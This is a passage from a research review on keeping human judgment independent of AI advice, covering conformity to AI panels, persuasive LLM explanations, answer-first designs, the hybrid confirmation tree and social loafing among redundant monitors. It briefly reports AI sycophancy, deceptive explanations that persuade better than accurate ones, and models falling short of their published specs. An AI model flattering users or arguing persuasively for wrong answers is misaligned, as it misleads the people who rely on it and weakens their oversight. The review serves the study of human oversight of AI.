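Tsuchiya and Baba also tested whether these feelings correlated with how often workers switched to the AIs' answer. Workers who felt more pressure switched more often in one group, which had five AIs and the reoffending task. Workers who thought the AIs were more intelligent than themselves switched more often in two groups. But the study tested 18 correlations, so about one would look significant by chance. The evidence is better for informational conformity than for social pressure, though neither is strongly supported.

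Some of the switching was also justified. If the AIs' errors were independent, a worker who disagreed with all three AIs would be wrong about 88% of the time, compared with 57% if the AIs were split two to one against the worker. The AIs were decision trees that had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it would be with independent errors, but it still gave workers some reason to switch.

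### What a dissenting AI changed

With three AIs, a single dissenter raised the share of correct answers that workers kept against a wrong majority from about 32% to 67%, averaged across the three tasks. With five AIs and one dissenter, workers kept more correct answers on two of the tasks and fewer on the third, but none of these differences was statistically clear.

A dissenter also made workers less likely to follow good advice. When all three AIs were right, workers corrected their own mistakes in 90% of cases on the income task, 54% on reoffending and 59% on dating. When one AI wrongly disagreed with the other two, these figures fell to 46%, 31% and 37%.

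The dissenter did little to help workers tell right majorities from wrong ones. Calculated from the group averages, d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier, ranges from about −0.2 to 0.5 for unanimous panels of three and from about 0.05 to 0.2 for split ones, all of which are low values. The dissenter mainly made workers more willing to reject the majority's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

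Workers were right to follow split panels of AIs less than unanimous ones, because split panels were less reliable. Even so, when three AIs disagreed, workers' final answers were more accurate than their first ones on all three tasks. This was also true when five AIs split four to one, but not when they split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the three-to-two result to confusion, although such a narrow majority also gives little information.

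The researchers let disagreements between the AIs arise naturally. These probably occurred on harder cases, so the cases themselves may explain part of the difference between unanimous and split panels. The percentages also vary widely between workers, since unanimous panels were seldom wrong and each worker would have seen few cases where they were.

The larger problem for someone whose job is to catch machine errors is that no AI disagrees on its own when disagreement would help most. If several AIs share an error, they all give the same wrong answer, and the person has to object alone. An organisation could deliberately present a dissenting view, as a later section discusses, but dissent that appears on every case doesn't show which cases are difficult.

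A company could also easily create a false majority by running five copies of one model under different names and presenting them as five advisers. In a further test with 88 new workers, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the AIs photographs, human names and a conversational tone. This didn't significantly change workers' accuracy or how often they followed the advice, so a false majority wouldn't have to look human to be effective.

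### Explanations for right and wrong answers

If people give way because of reputation or numbers, explanations can help by giving them reasons to examine, provided wrong answers come with visibly worse reasons. But a language model can write a fluent case for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such explanations help. Their 320 online participants predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. GPT-4o's predictions were right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

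Participants were about equally accurate in all four groups. Those who saw a neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction, and the somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. The researchers analyzed right and wrong predictions separately and found that much of the increase came from wrong ones. They hadn't planned this analysis, so the finding is tentative, but it would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often didn't make participants more accurate.

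The most persuasive explanations didn't produce the most agreement. Marusich and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it didn't. They suggest that participants may have found the extreme versions, which used exaggerated language, unconvincing. Participants who read those versions also took longer to decide, even though the clock started only once the whole explanation had appeared. Because plain explanations had the clearest effect on agreement, an organisation can't prevent the problem just by banning manipulative language.

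All participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, but this feedback alone did not stop them from following wrong advice more often when it came with an explanation. Written explanations had a similar effect in the tutor experiment described earlier. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, by contrast, people who received such feedback along with a bonus became much better at rejecting the chatbot's wrong answers.

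According to Marusich and colleagues, Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations could be more persuasive than accurate ones. Asking whether an explanation sounds reasonable is therefore a poor way to look for errors.

### Harmful changes of mind

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied when people abandon a correct judgment for an AI's wrong one. They had 200 online participants judge, with advice from an AI, whether each of 12 used cars was worth above or below $15,000. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car, such as its age, had most influenced the AI's answer. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was wrong half the time.

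Participants made an average of about 1.0 harmful change and 0.6 helpful changes each. The advice therefore lowered the average score by about 0.4 correct answers out of 12, although more than half of the participants made no harmful changes.

After the task, participants rated how clearly they felt they understood the AI's reasoning (transparency), how competent they thought it was and how responsible they thought it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues used these ratings to estimate how transparency was related to harmful changes. Positive numbers mean more harmful changes.

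| How transparency was related to harmful changes | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Directly | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI more responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

On this account, people who feel they understand the AI are better at avoiding its errors in one respect, but they also think it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and these attitudes outweigh the benefit. The finding about responsibility plausibly applies to many workplaces, since someone who thinks the system will take the blame has less reason to insist on an objection.

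The study provides weaker evidence about explanations themselves. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful changes was only 0.105, or about 0.3 extra harmful changes per person. In a sample of 200, a correlation that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Explanations did make people feel that they understood the AI better, but the rest of the argument depends on ratings that couldn't be randomly assigned. Participants who had often followed the AI may have described it as competent afterwards to make sense of their own behaviour.

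So the experiment doesn't establish that explanations increase harmful changes of mind, but it adds to the evidence that people can find an AI easier to understand without becoming much better at spotting its mistakes.

### Advice that people can question

An AI system could make its advice easier to contradict, most directly by stating its uncertainty. This helps if its confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a machine misreads 10 of 1,000 X-rays and marks 100 of its readings as uncertain, including 8 of the errors. The marked readings have an error rate of 8%. A reader who checks only those will probably miss the 2 errors in the other 900.

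A warning that is the same on every X-ray can make people more sceptical, but it can't direct their scepticism to the right cases.

Some evidence suggests that stating uncertainty helps. Marusich and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people made better decisions with information about an AI's uncertainty than with its prediction alone. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance.

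Even a constant disclaimer may help when the AI is often wrong. Bo and colleagues (2025, summarised by Marusich and colleagues) found that a persistent disclaimer tended to improve people's reliance on a language model's answers to questions from a law school entrance test. Other measures reduced overreliance but slowed people down. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so almost any increase in scepticism was likely to help. The same disclaimer might help little with a machine that fails once in 1,000 cases.

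The AI can also show evidence that people can check for themselves. If it says only that "the shipment matches known patterns of weapons smuggling", an intelligence officer has to trust its interpretation. With a link to the shipping record, the officer can check whether the AI has read it correctly. However, workers in the emissions study had the original tables and still missed most errors that required specialist knowledge to spot. If the AI chooses which records to show, people may also miss evidence that it overlooked.

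The AI could also present the best case against its own answer. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest showing the reasoning of disagreeing AIs side by side, or having the AIs debate before they advise anyone. They didn't test either idea, and they warn that filtering out too much disagreement could leave people with a misleading consensus. A language model that argues equally well against right and wrong answers would also make people doubt its answers without helping them tell which are wrong, just as its explanations make people agree without improving accuracy.

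Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with whatever people suggest, causes a different problem. Suppose a doctor tells a sycophantic chatbot that a patient probably has pneumonia and asks whether it agrees. Its agreement gives no evidence for the diagnosis, but the doctor may take it as independent confirmation. A sycophantic AI is also useless for testing an objection, because it gives way to mistaken objections as readily as to correct ones. Designers who want to make advice easier to contradict therefore shouldn't make the AI abandon it at the first sign of disagreement.

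Finally, the AI can withhold its answer until the person has reached their own. The answer then can't influence the person's first judgment, although the person may still abandon that judgment after seeing it, as workers in Tsuchiya and Baba's study often did.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers have begun to write some of this conduct into public documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic uses one such document, *Claude's Constitution*, in training its Claude models. In it, the company asks Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves, which includes offering balanced perspectives where relevant, being wary of promoting its own views and "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude".

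Anthropic's main reason is scale. Claude talks with so many people that nudging them all towards one view could affect society far more than one person doing the same. In engineering terms, a mistaken view that Claude spread this way would be a common cause of failure.

The constitution also covers several of the behaviours above. Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and avoid deliberately vague answers. Anthropic allows Claude to withhold its opinion and doesn't count this as dishonest, so a user could reasonably ask it to wait before giving one. Claude may also write counterarguments it doesn't accept if a user asks for them.

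Anthropic accepts some dependence on AI. It compares healthy dependence to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, and wants people's trust to depend on how reliable the source is. Such calibrated trust can still let errors through.

The document applies to the general-access Claude models, but Anthropic has other models for specialised uses that don't fully fit it. Companies that build products on Claude can also restrict the tasks it performs and the questions it answers. A hospital or an army would therefore have to examine the particular product it uses, including whether the screen shows any uncertainty the model expresses.

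OpenAI (2025) says its equivalent, the Model Spec, outlines the intended behaviour of the models in its products. The rules in the February 2025 version include avoiding sycophancy, expressing uncertainty, stating assumptions and presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the same version contrasts a "firm sounding board" with "a sponge that doles out praise".

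### Whether models comply and people benefit

Both companies acknowledge that their models' behaviour does not fully match these documents. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as partly a description of current behaviour and partly a target.

OpenAI has measured this gap. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, gave several OpenAI models 596 short test conversations covering 225 requirements in OpenAI's Model Spec. A separate run of GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models tested, graded each response from 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median grade over five attempts was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

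These figures cover the whole Spec, most of which has nothing to do with independent judgment. With fewer than three conversations per requirement on average, the test provides little evidence about any single rule, such as the one on expressing uncertainty. The conversations were also simple and everyday, without the long exchanges in which a user keeps pressing a mistaken view. The highest-scoring model also did the grading, which could have favoured it, although researchers checked the grading instructions against human judgments. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

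Even if a model followed these rules perfectly, that wouldn't show that people make better decisions with it. It could express uncertainty that satisfies a grader but that users skim past, or offer balanced perspectives that leave users no better at recognising its errors. To test this, researchers would need to have two groups judge cases with known answers, one using a model that follows the rules and the other using a model that doesn't, and count how many of the model's right and wrong answers each group rejects.

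## Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The simplest way to keep a person's judgment independent is to have them commit to an answer before they see the machine's. If a radiologist has already recorded a fracture, a program that finds none can't have influenced that reading. The hospital also gets a record of the disagreement, which it wouldn't have if the radiologist had seen the program's reading first and gone along with it.

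Researchers have tested three main versions:

- In answer-then-revise designs, the person records an answer, sees the machine's, and may then change their own.
- With delayed advice, the machine's answer appears after a fixed wait.
- With advice on request, the machine's answer stays hidden until the person asks for it.

Of the three designs, only answer-then-revise requires the person to produce a judgment. People may not use a delay to think about the case, and when advice is given on request, they can ask for it as soon as the case opens. Even a required answer may be careless if the person knows that help is coming. None of the designs gives the person evidence different from the machine's, so a radiologist and a program can still independently misread the same faint fracture.

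### Cognitive forcing

In medicine, a "cognitive forcing function" is an interruption that makes a doctor think again when making a decision, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the pictures.

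Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others used one of the three designs above, and the delayed version had a 30-second wait. A comparison group had no AI.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

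Forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the right answer when the AI was wrong, but people using it still did much worse on those pictures than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Based on the reported averages, people using the forcing designs were right on about 67% of the pictures the AI got right, compared with 72% for people who saw its advice at once. Discrimination (d′), calculated from the same averages, was about 0.5 with forcing and 0.2 without, so forcing seems to have made people a little better at telling right advice from wrong, as well as more sceptical.

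The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that committing to an answer works better than waiting for advice or asking for it.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing helped both halves find the right ingredient. On the harder task of also choosing the best substitute, only the half with a high need for cognition clearly improved, from 2% to 11%. People who dislike effortful thinking gained less on this task, though they may be the ones who most need the interruption.

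### Radiologists who judged first

Professionals may respond differently from online volunteers because they have settled ways of working and more confidence in their own judgment. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own.

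| | Advice from the start | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported findings that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right, clearer findings | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, clearer findings | 62% | 66% |

The "clearer findings" are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree. The results resemble those of the meal experiment. When radiologists judged first, the AI's errors influenced them less, but its correct answers also helped them less. With so few participants, though, the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The order also seemed to matter less for findings that required immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of the flagged critical findings when they had advice from the start and 65% when they judged first. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but they suggest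 radiologists may have made more effort on critical findings.

Radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 assessments, and changed only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. The AI was right on 94% of findings, a higher rate than either group's, so many of the conflicting answers they kept were probably wrong.

They were also less likely than the other group to say they would ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This is a serious drawback if independent judgments are meant to reveal cases that need another look. An organisation that asks people to commit first should probably not leave them to decide which disagreements to pursue.

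### Mixed results elsewhere

Other tests found little or no benefit. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in a 373-person experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. The failure was clearest among participants with a low need for cognition. Fogliato and colleagues mention two earlier experiments with lay people. Judging first improved accuracy marginally in one and made no detectable difference in the other.

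Committing to an answer first is also only a partial remedy, because many of the people who accept wrong advice in experiments have already done so. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured overreliance, underreliance or both. Twenty used a sequential procedure, in which participants typically answer, see the advice and answer again. Researchers like it because it shows who changed their mind. Twenty of the 22 studies also used novices, so they provide little evidence about how experts behave.

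Any benefit of judging before seeing the machine's answer may last only while people follow that procedure. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which 552 American adults practised judging ten health claims. Some saw an AI's answer first, while others started with the evidence. About eight days later, the 474 who returned judged 16 new claims from evidence alone. Those who had started with the evidence did no better than those who had started with the answer, and the estimated difference slightly favoured the answer-first group. The AI's answers were always correct during practice, so participants could not practise catching its errors.

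### Time and satisfaction

A fixed 30-second delay on each of 1,000 X-rays would add more than eight hours of work. Requiring an answer first may add much less time, since the person has to look at the case anyway. Veterinary radiologists in both of Fogliato's groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But individual averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the groups. Answering before seeing the AI's estimate may matter more under a deadline, because the estimate influenced the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study slightly more when they were in a hurry.

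People may not like the procedure. In the meal experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, versus 2.64 for immediate advice). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and preference, but those differences could be due to chance. Across the designs, people tended to do best on the cases the AI got wrong when they trusted and liked the system least. The veterinary radiologists who judged first found the AI less useful than the other group did, and were less inclined to think it made them faster or more confident.

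Low satisfaction matters because busy staff find ways around procedures that annoy them, such as entering "no fracture" every time to reveal the program's answer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, based partly on how uncertain the AI is. That would save time but leave people unprotected against errors the AI makes with high confidence.

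### The hybrid confirmation tree

Answer-then-revise designs protect the first judgment, then ask the same person to choose between it and the machine's. The hybrid confirmation tree gives that choice to somebody else. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compare it with the usual AI-as-advisor arrangement. The tree has three steps:

1. A person and the AI judge the case separately.
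2. If they agree, their answer becomes the decision.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer becomes the decision.

At least one person has therefore reached every final answer without help from the AI. The tree suits breast screening because European guidelines already recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram independently. The AI would replace one of them, and the second radiologist would read only the disputed cases.

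Suppose each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *m*, and that all their errors are independent. The tree reaches the right answer in three ways, one for each term of its formula: the first person and the AI are both right, the two people are right and the AI is wrong, or the AI and the second person are right and the first person is wrong.

Accuracy of the tree = *h* × *m* + *h* × (1 − *m*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *m* × *h*

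The formula for AI-as-advisor needs two more quantities. Among cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, *a* is the share of correct advice the person accepts and *w* is the share of wrong advice they accept. The model assumes that people never change an answer that matches the AI's.

Accuracy of AI-as-advisor = *h* × *m* + *h* × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *w*) + (1 − *h*) × *m* × *a*

Suppose people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, and their errors are fully independent. If a second person decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree, the tree is right 0.68 + 0.096 + 0.136 = 91.2% of the time. It needs the second person in 29% of cases.

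Real errors are not independent. In Berger and colleagues' ten pooled datasets, second judges, or tiebreakers, were right in 71% of disputes where the AI was right and 47% of those where it was wrong. People who received AI advice accepted it 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. With these rates, accuracy in the example is 85.7% for the tree and 83.4% for AI-as-advisor.

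| Out of 1,000 illustrative cases | Tree, full independence | Tree, pooled rates | AI-as-advisor, pooled rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors stopped (out of 150) | 96 | 56 | 96 |
| Machine errors that get through | 54 | 94 | 54 |
| Errors on cases the machine got right | 34 | 49 | 112 |
| Total errors | 88 | 143 | 166 |

These figures show how much the tree depends on independence, though they describe an invented case and don't predict the results of any real system. With the pooled rates, the tree makes only 7 fewer errors than the AI alone and requires 1,290 human judgments.

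The formula also shows how accurate a machine can be before the tree stops improving on it. With full independence, the tree beats the machine alone only if the machine's odds of being right are lower than the square of the person's odds. Someone who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, which square to 16 to 1, so the tree helps only if the machine is right less than about 94% of the time. For someone who is right 90% of the time, the limit is about 98.8%. The machine in the earlier X-ray example was right 99% of the time, which is why a second reader made matters worse.

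### Results from ten datasets

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The ten datasets cover skin cancer, growths found during colonoscopies, deepfake videos, news headlines, criminal rearrest, fake hotel reviews, and whether reviews of beers and books were positive. In each dataset, people made some judgments with AI advice and some without. To simulate the tree, the researchers paired people who had judged the same case without advice and treated one as the first judge and the other as the tiebreaker.

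The tree was more accurate than AI-as-advisor in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a plausible range of about 3.7 to 5.3. In four of the datasets, the plausible range included no gain.

The tree needed a tiebreaker in 20% of cases when experts judged colonoscopy videos and in 49% when lay people judged hotel reviews. It therefore used 20% to 49% more human judgments than AI-as-advisor, and some of its advantage comes from the extra judgments.

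The tree was still more accurate than AI advice that came with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. The three worse results all involved hotel reviews, where people without AI were right only 51% of the time, so a tiebreaker was close to guessing and added little.

The choice of tiebreaker also made a large difference elsewhere. The researchers divided people into high, middle and low performers. Adding a high-performing tiebreaker raised accuracy by 17 percentage points for low-performing first judges and 5.6 points for high-performing ones, compared with giving the first judge AI advice. With a low-performing tiebreaker, the tree was slightly less accurate than AI advice for all three groups. A hospital should therefore have its senior radiologists settle disagreements, and they would then see only the disputed cases.

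The tree compares less favourably with the machine alone. In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the tree on six datasets, some of them covering the same subjects. It was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six datasets. A hospital that trusted these measurements and cared only about average accuracy would have used the machine alone.

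### Machine errors that get through

When the AI was wrong, which is when a human check matters most, the tree was 11.9 percentage points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people without it. When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice. The AI was right in 77% of cases on average, so the tree was more accurate overall than people with advice.

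The difference arises in the disputed cases. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, whereas 80% of advised people kept their own correct answer. Advised people only had to keep the right answer they had already found, while tiebreakers had to find it themselves, on cases that may be difficult for people as well as for the AI. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, tiebreakers would have been right equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. They were right 71% of the time when it was right, so the drop to 47% is a sign that people and the AI tend to err on the same cases.

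However, advised people were not much better at recognising the AI's mistakes. They kept their own answer in 80% of disputes where the AI was wrong, but also in 66% of those where it was right. This gives a d′ of about 0.43, compared with about 0.48 for the tiebreakers. The two groups therefore differed mostly in response bias, because advised people tended to keep their first answer whatever the AI recommended.

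An organisation might therefore also get most of the tree's advantage without a second person. Suppose the advised people in the illustration kept the same d′ but accepted correct advice as often as tiebreakers sided with a correct AI. They would then reject about 45% of the wrong advice that contradicted them, and their accuracy would rise from 83.4% to about 85.5%, almost the same as the tree's. They would also let through about as many machine errors as the tree does.

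Which arrangement is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the illustration, for every 1,000 cases, the tree lets through about 40 more machine errors than AI-as-advisor but leads to about 63 fewer errors on cases the machine got right. If a machine error that gets through does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as an error on a case the machine got right, AI-as-advisor is better, even though it is less accurate.

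Investigating a disagreement, as in the earlier X-ray example, might work better than settling it by a deciding vote on the same evidence. The datasets can't show how well investigating would work, because tiebreakers in the simulation had no evidence beyond the original case.

Neither arrangement helps when the first person makes the same mistake as the AI. The tree accepts their shared answer at once, and an advised person has no reason to reconsider. Across the datasets, the AI was wrong in about 23% of cases. The first person disagreed with it in a little over half of those, or about 13% of all cases. In the remaining 10% or so, both gave the same wrong answer and nobody looked again. An organisation could find some of these errors by sending a random sample of agreed cases to a second person.

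The organisation could also adjust the machine. Many AI systems estimate the probability of a problem and report one only when that probability reaches a threshold the organisation chooses. Berger and colleagues point out that lowering this threshold makes the tree miss fewer problems but raise more false alarms. In the extreme case, a program labels every skin lesion malignant, so the tree clears a lesion only if two people independently judge it benign. This protects against missed cancers, including those that both the program and the first doctor would otherwise have missed, but not against unnecessary treatment.

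### From simulation to practice

Nobody in the ten datasets served as a tiebreaker. A real tiebreaker would know the case was in dispute and might examine it more carefully, which could raise the 47%. The first person might be less careful, knowing that a colleague would see some of the cases. The next section examines this problem.

In six of the ten datasets, the same people had judged each case alone before they saw the AI's answer, in three of them only moments before. The tree was therefore compared partly with answer-then-revise, and committing to an answer first may have contributed to people's reluctance to change it. For the other four datasets, the researchers had to estimate how often people accepted advice by comparing separate groups with and without AI.

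The machines in the datasets were also much less accurate than many systems in serious use, with accuracy between 52% and 87%. If a machine is right 99% of the time, most disputes would come from the first person's mistakes. In the X-ray example with independent errors, the machine is wrong in only 9 of the 108 disputes. A tiebreaker who could see which answer came from the machine would soon learn to side with it, so the tree would need to hide both earlier answers until the tiebreaker had decided.

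## Second reviewers and appointed challengers

If reviewers look less carefully because they know a colleague will also see the case, two of them may catch no more machine errors than one who feels solely responsible.

### Crews and single operators

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on simulated flights. The students followed a moving target with a joystick, watched several gauges and pressed a button each time their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. An automatic aid told them when to respond, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right, so they could have caught every error by checking the map and gauges.

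On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid had missed and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions, according to Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*. Pairs did not differ significantly from people working alone on either measure. If two people each miss 31% of events (1.85 out of six) independently, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 out of six. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would very probably have detected a benefit that large.

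The set-up limited what the second person could do. Co-pilots had to solve 75 multiplication problems while they watched the screen, and only the pilot pressed the buttons. A co-pilot who noticed an error still had to get the pilot to respond, so some pairs may have failed even though the co-pilot noticed the error.

In another experiment in the same report, students working alone with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. Yet the aid raised the average number of correct responses across all 100 events from 83.7 to 88.7. Switching it off would have prevented nearly all of those omissions but caused more errors on the other events.

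A 2001 companion study of professional aircrews by Mosier and colleagues also found no obvious benefit from teamwork. It is a weaker test because its NASA simulation included no pilots flying alone.

A second pilot can still make flying safer by sharing the work. ALPA's *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck* describes a US government experiment with 36 pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. When equipment failed, pilots flying alone had a much higher workload, and errors rose with workload. ALPA is a pilots' union that campaigns against single-pilot airliners, so it is not a neutral source. The finding also doesn't show that second pilots catch the automation's mistakes.

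### Less checking when the job is shared

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. The psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams explain it by what people expect their effort to achieve. If a partner already checks 80% of a machine's decisions, your checks add something only for the other 20%. And if your employer sees only the team's result, your employer can't tell which of you did the checking.

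Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, counted how often people checked an automatic system's diagnoses. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes, doing arithmetic and changing the coolant while the system made 144 diagnoses. To verify a diagnosis, they had to open two sets of readings. Half of the participants believed that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only their joint result would count.

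People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Together, the two partners covered 125. Two people who each checked 112 independently would have covered about 137, so the pairs lost roughly half of the expected gain to loafing. The difference between 125 and 112 could be due to chance. People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while people with partners checked slightly less. The automatic system never made a mistake, so these figures don't directly measure errors caught.

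Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, ran two experiments that did include failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined result was no better than a single person's. When people in pairs expected individual feedback after the session, they checked about as much as people working alone, so the pairs found more failures than one person did. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had already found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing.

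Telling people they are accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make professional pilots accountable for their performance in a flight simulator, with no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this doesn't establish that feeling accountable caused the extra checking or the lower error rate.

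### When more guards mean less security

In a 2004 article on protecting nuclear facilities, Scott Sagan argued that adding guards can reduce security, partly because of loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey summarise an example in which each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Suppose one guard notices 90% of intruders, each extra guard lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, and their lapses are otherwise independent.

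| Guards | Intruders each guard notices | Intruders at least one guard notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 75% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 60% | 93.6% |
| 4 | 45% | 90.8% |
| 5 | 30% | 83.2% |

Two guards are better than one, a third adds nothing, and five are worse than one. The assumed 15-point drop is not extreme. In the chemical plant experiment, believing that somebody else was also monitoring lowered each person's rate of checking by 19 points, from 78% to 59%.

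Sagan had two further worries that apply even if every guard stays alert. The first is that a new guard may be a thief or help one, so each extra guard is also a possible source of failure. The second is that managers who feel well protected may take more risks, as a hospital would if it appointed a second reader and then halved the time allowed for each scan.

### Double checks that worked

Pairs did much better in Cymek's 2024 experiments, which involved no automation. Participants searched 320 images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E hidden among visual noise and similar letters. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second of two inspectors. Cymek later combined the targets that first and second inspectors had found.

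People working alone found 40% of the targets, while pairs found 71% when the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks. That is slightly more than the 64% expected from two people who each search as well as someone working alone. Pairs also raised more false alarms, but only 3.0 per 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

In the other experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for the first 240 images but omitted every target in the last 80. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds compared with 8.9), but not significantly less than people working alone. On the last 80 images, pairs found 67% of the targets, while people working alone found 36%.

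Several differences could explain why these pairs succeeded where Skitka's did not. These pairs had only one task. A single person missed more than half of the targets, which left plenty for a partner to find. And a target counted as soon as either person marked it, so neither had to persuade the other.

Hiding the first answer made little difference to these pairs, but it may matter more for busy people. Cymek reviews earlier experiments in which participants checked chemical products while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw a reliable partner's decisions checked far less than people working alone, while those who didn't see them kept up their effort. Even so, pairs in both arrangements found more faults than individuals.

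### A robot as the first inspector

People may loaf in the same way when the first inspector is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone, and others received each board after a robot arm had apparently inspected it and marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but the robot missed five defects in the last quarter.

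On average, people working alone found 4.2 of those five, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each image and took about the same time. The researchers suspect that people working with the robot looked at the boards without properly taking in what they saw. If so, a supervisor can't use the time reviewers spend on a case, or the parts of it they open, to tell whether they are paying attention.

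The evidence is weak. The reported test statistic implies that chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time. The experiment also can't separate social loafing from the complacency that any reliable machine produces, whether or not people think of it as a teammate.

The robot still helped a great deal. If participants kept all of its correct marks, each person and the robot together found about 94 of the 96 defects, compared with about 77 for a person alone. Reduced attention led to roughly one more missed defect, which would matter little in a cheap circuit board but a great deal in an aircraft.

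### Groups that discuss the machine's answer

The inspectors in these experiments never talked to each other. Discussion could help, because one person who sees the flaw in a machine's answer can explain it to the rest. *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 master's students and 19 logic puzzles. A simulated chatbot answered 13 puzzles correctly and six incorrectly. Its first nine answers were all correct so that the students would come to trust it.

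All the students first answered each puzzle alone. Then 22 of them saw the chatbot's answer and made a final decision by themselves. The others worked in groups of four, some of which discussed the puzzle before seeing the chatbot's answer and some after.
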